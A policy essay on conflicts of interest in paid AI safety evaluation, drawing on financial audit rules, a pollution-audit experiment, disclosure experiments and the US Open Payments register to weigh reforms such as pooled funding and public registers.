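| Accounts of a listed US company | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors, with public notice | Detailed legal rules and an outside inspector |

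### What financial auditing can teach

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for over a century, sometimes with bad results. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which still had companies pay their auditors but changed many of the rules governing the arrangement.

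The act stops auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. A similar rule would work well for AI, and it resembles what the researchers' letter asked for. Anthropic could still hire Accenture to sell Claude or to evaluate it, but not both. However, few organisations can test frontier models, and a strict ban might exclude some of the best. A temporary exemption with full disclosure would be reasonable for a specialist like Goodfire, but not for Accenture, which is large enough to choose one role.

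Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the partner who leads an audit to step down after five years, so that a long relationship with the client doesn't bias their judgment. This rule currently fits AI poorly. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and hopes to return for about eight more, so it is more likely to worry about being asked back than to get too close to the company. Evaluators would benefit more from a fixed term of two or three years that the lab couldn't end early.

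A committee of independent directors chooses the auditor and oversees the work. Labs could adopt this practice without waiting for a law. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the evaluators, since its trustees own no shares. At OpenAI, the natural choice is the nonprofit's safety committee, which can already halt a release. Neither body is perfectly independent, but both have less reason than an executive to prefer a lenient evaluator.

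When a listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with that account. A similar rule for AI would cost almost nothing. If a lab dropped Northgate after a harsh report, the public would know within a week, and the next firm would know that its own dismissal would be public too.

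Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which re-examines a selection of audits each year. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024. They tend to pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but even a well-regulated profession can miss a lot. An AI inspector could rerun some of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model. Its job would be harder than the board's, because accountants have agreed rules for what counts as revenue, while there is no agreement on how much deception in a test makes a model too dangerous to release.

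The better long-term answer is probably to stop labs from choosing and paying their evaluators. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this approach on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then polluted less.

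The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and chimney smoke is easier to measure than a model's intentions. The experiment is still the best evidence available for the pooled funding that Anthropic says it wants. If five labs each paid $40 million a year, the common fund would receive $200 million annually, and an independent body could decide who examined which lab.

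A pool would not by itself give evaluators access, so a law or contract would also have to require labs to admit whoever the body sent. Labs will object that this exposes their secrets to people they didn't choose. Technology can partly address that objection and can also protect the evaluator's secrets. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind could not see the evaluator's test prompts. If Epoch had been able to test o3 that way in December 2024, OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without seeing the problems.

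## What payment registers and experiments show about disclosure

Epoch has promised to publish its industry funding, Jay Clayton had to list his shares, and Anthropic had to describe what its founders own. These measures are useful only if somebody behaves differently once an interest is public. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, points out that nearly every policy against conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Psychologists have tested the effects of disclosure in the laboratory, and economists and medical researchers have studied what happened when the US government began publishing drug companies' payments to doctors.

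### The jar of coins

The best-known experiment, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into guessers and advisers. Guessers saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from three feet away, and could earn up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an anonymous guesser.

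Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The others earned more when it was too high, and half of their guessers were told this in large bold type under the advice. The table shows averages from Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same title. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
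|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers who wanted a high guess exaggerated by about $3 when the guesser didn't know about their incentive and by about $7 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive made larger errors and earned less.

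According to Cain and colleagues, disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, partly because they felt that guessers had had fair warning and partly because they expected guessers to discount the advice. Guessers did not discount it enough to make up for the exaggeration. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but guesses went from an average of $3.35 below the advice to $6.02 below it, a difference of only $2.67.

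It's hard to know how much to adjust for a bias. In another experiment in the thesis, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a number that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the number came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers still shifted towards the number, and the warnings made no significant difference. A director would have the same trouble with a safety report by Dana, the evaluator with $4 million of shares. If she discloses her shares and puts the chance of a serious failure at 1 per cent, the director can't tell whether to assume 1.5 per cent or 5 per cent.

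In the coin experiment, the average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, because the students tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice happened to correct this. The students still did worse because their guesses were more scattered, and so typically further from the truth. The rise in their errors was statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings just missed the usual threshold.

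A second experiment largely avoided this problem by using house prices, which people judge better than coins. It had 261 participants, and each adviser advised the same guesser on four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when they disclosed nothing and $255,394 when they had to handwrite a disclosure. This time guessers discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. According to Cain, the effects on earnings were still similar to those in the coin experiment.

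### When disclosure helps

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people correct for biased advice better when they see it next to unbiased advice. This is a good reason to let METR, which takes no money from labs, examine the same models as Accenture, which Anthropic pays.

In later experiments, some of the same researchers let advisers turn down the conflict of interest. More advisers did so when keeping it meant having to disclose it, and the people they advised benefited. The advisers in the coin experiment didn't have that choice. Dana would have it only if her lab offered to pay her in cash.

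Other experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms can prevent disclosure from making advice worse. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favourable results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but he has a point about people like Dana, who may lean towards a pass without realising it. On the other hand, Dana has a professional reputation to lose, while the students in the coin experiment were anonymous and playing for a few dollars.

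Cain also warns that people can feel obliged to serve an interest once everyone knows about it. This could be a particular problem inside a company, where the person disclosing the interest may be the boss. OpenAI's staff knew that Sam Altman owned part of Helion. The company turned down the investment he proposed, but some staff found the request unnerving.

### What Open Payments records

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires drug and medical device companies to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. Since 2021, companies have also had to report what they give to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other practitioners. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, publishes the reports in a free searchable database called Open Payments.

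According to CMS's *Data Collection*, a company can leave out any payment below $13.82 in 2026, unless its payments to the recipient exceed $138.13 over the year. A company that bought a doctor ten $13 lunches could leave them all out, but if it bought an eleventh, it would have to report all eleven. The company reports the recipient, the amount and any drug or device involved. MSMS's *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th* (2026) explains that doctors can check their entries before publication. The 2023 plan to map incentives with language models lacks this safeguard.

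The Open Payments register for 2025 lists $14.67 billion. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) breaks this down into $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion for other payments, such as meals, travel and consulting, and $1.25 billion in ownership or investment interests held by doctors and their families. The register covers 667,898 physicians and 362,261 other practitioners.

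Patients rarely look at Open Payments. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys in which fewer than 5 per cent of American adults knew about their doctor's payments or had used the website. Drug companies may use it more. The marketing researcher Puneet Manchanda told Medical Xpress (2019) that companies seemed to move money towards their more loyal doctors once they could see whom their rivals were paying.

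### Payments after disclosure

There is some evidence that the payments influence prescribing. *Physician Payments from Industry* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) linked larger payments to higher prescribing costs among 725,169 people who prescribed drugs under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. This is only a correlation, and companies may be paying the doctors who already prescribe the most.

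Most studies of disclosure compare places or people newly subject to disclosure rules with others whose rules did not change. If payments fell by 10 per cent in a state with a new law and by 4 per cent in a neighbouring state, researchers would attribute the 6-percentage-point difference to the law. This estimate is valid only if payments in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend.

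*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) followed 50,000 doctors and 16 diabetes drugs for 29 months and found no significant average change in payments after the data went online. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed the most. But doctors and companies already knew publication was coming, and the study would have missed any change they made beforehand.

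Disclosure seems to reduce small payments more than large ones. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that in states requiring public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) found that four large drug companies bought meals for fewer doctors after the federal law, but their travel payments did not change significantly. Each comparison in that study had only 16 observations, so its evidence is weak.

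The same researchers, Cheng, Duan and Zhou, later argued in *From symbolism to substance* (2025) that disclosure works only if the law is strict. They attribute a 44 per cent cut in travel payments to a Massachusetts law with a $50 reporting threshold, a searchable database and fines of up to $5,000 per violation. They found little effect from weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia.

The 44 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It measures how far travel payments fell in Maryland, relative to Massachusetts, after the federal law came in. The researchers infer that Massachusetts' own law had already had this effect there. When they compared Massachusetts with four neighbouring states in their 2024 study, they found no significant difference in travel payments. Massachusetts also made companies adopt a code of conduct and audit their compliance with it, so any effect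 of its law may not be due to disclosure alone.

### Prescribing after disclosure

Several studies found that doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after disclosure laws, though their estimates of the effect differ. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border. Prescriptions of brand-name drugs fell by 31 to 56 per cent, depending on the type of drug, according to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020).

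Prescriptions for generic versions also fell, by 25 to 33 per cent, even though their makers rarely pay doctors. The researchers suggest that doctors became more careful about overdiagnosis. But something unrelated to the law may have reduced prescribing in Massachusetts. If this other factor cut all prescriptions by 30 per cent, and prescriptions for a branded drug fell by 50 per cent, disclosure would explain a fall of only about 29 per cent (1 − 0.5/0.7).

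*Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller, more believable estimate for the federal law. It used records from three national insurers to study new prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol. The comparison group was doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already had disclosure laws. Brand-name prescriptions fell by 7 per cent overall, and by 15 per cent among the third of doctors whose prescribing had cost the most. Generic prescriptions hardly changed, so an unrelated fall in prescribing is a less likely explanation. The data end in 2015, so they can't show whether the effect lasted.

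The 2021 expansion had much less effect. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the newly covered nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists with doctors, in a sample of 1.25 million clinicians. The newly covered group's share of generic prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more than doctors' did. The group already prescribed generics 85 per cent of the time, so it had less room to change. The study also had to adjust for slightly different trends in the two groups before 2021, and the expansion came during the COVID-19 pandemic.

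### Who reacts to a register

A register can influence the people listed in it, the audience they serve, and the journalists and enforcers who look for misconduct. The evidence is strongest for the people listed. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied 5,730 doctors in five states and found that those in Massachusetts began prescribing fewer brand-name drugs before the state had released any data. Li and colleagues found the clearest fall after companies began recording payments but before anyone could read the records. Patients can't have caused either change. The most likely explanation is that some doctors didn't want to look biased, so they refused payments or became more careful about what they prescribed.

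People may react to disclosure in general without learning anything about the particular person whose payments are disclosed. Kanter and colleagues surveyed the same American adults in 2014, around the first national release of data on payments to doctors, and again in 2016. Among the 1,388 who had kept the same doctor, trust in that doctor fell by 0.56 points on a scale from 5 to 25, relative to trust in states that had already published payments. It fell whether or not respondents knew that their own doctor had taken money. The effect is small, and only 144 of the respondents lived in the comparison states. The study also left out people who had changed doctors, and those who lost the most trust may have been among them.

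If an AI register caused a similar reaction, METR could unfairly lose public trust because other evaluators took lab money. The register could reduce this problem by also listing evaluators that had received nothing. Disclosing in person may work differently. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* cites studies in which patients trusted doctors as much, or more, when the doctors told them about their industry ties. Patients may therefore end up trusting biased advice more.

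Journalists and prosecutors can use the database even if no patient opens it. In 2018 The New York Times and ProPublica used Open Payments to show that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, had failed to disclose millions of dollars from companies in dozens of research articles. He resigned within days. The reporters could discover this because they were able to compare the companies' reports with his own statements. Prosecutors can also use payment records in cases under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids paying doctors for business from federal health programmes. The effect on the whole profession is harder to measure, because it is unclear how many other doctors a scandal deters.

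Public Citizen (2024) concludes that publishing the data has deterred neither the payments nor their influence. This fairly describes total payments, which have stayed in the billions. But most of that money is for research, and the total can obscure other changes, such as the fall in brand-name statin prescriptions.

### What medicine has that AI lacks

Doctors make huge numbers of similar decisions, so researchers can detect a change of a few per cent. A frontier lab makes far fewer. Suppose executives with shares override half of all safety warnings, and a register would reduce that to 40 per cent. An investigator would need about 385 warnings from before the register and 385 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. At 20 warnings a year, that would take nearly 40 years. A comparison group would also be hard to find, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based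 in San Francisco and a Californian law would cover both.

Medicine also has outcomes that are fairly easy to measure. A generic statin contains the same active ingredient as the branded version and costs less, so a shift towards generics usually saves patients or insurers money. But if an AI lab's executives delayed more releases after disclosing their shares, it could mean that they had become more careful or that their newer models were more dangerous.

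Open Payments also relies on a law that requires companies to report the payments they make. No similar law makes AI labs report all their fees to evaluators and grants to academics. CMS estimated that compliance costs the drug and device industry $180 million a year for a register that covers about a million people, so an AI register would probably be cheap. Until there is a law, conferences could require authors to declare their interests. Hagendorff and Meding recommend this for machine learning research. They cite Cain's experiments but think transparency is worth having despite its side effects.

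The sums also differ. Among doctors in Perlis and Perlis's study who received anything in 2013, the median total was $138. A doctor can easily give up $138 of lunches to stay off a list, but Dana would have to give up $4 million of shares. An AI register would therefore be more likely to discourage modest consulting fees and paid travel than to make anyone sell a large stake.

Journalists might find an AI register more useful than Open Payments, because few people make the important decisions about AI. Reporters could read every entry for the executives and senior safety staff of five labs, which nobody could do with the 17 million records in Open Payments. Publicity has already helped to stop Greg Brockman's second gift to Leading the Future, though he still has his stake of nearly $30 billion in OpenAI.
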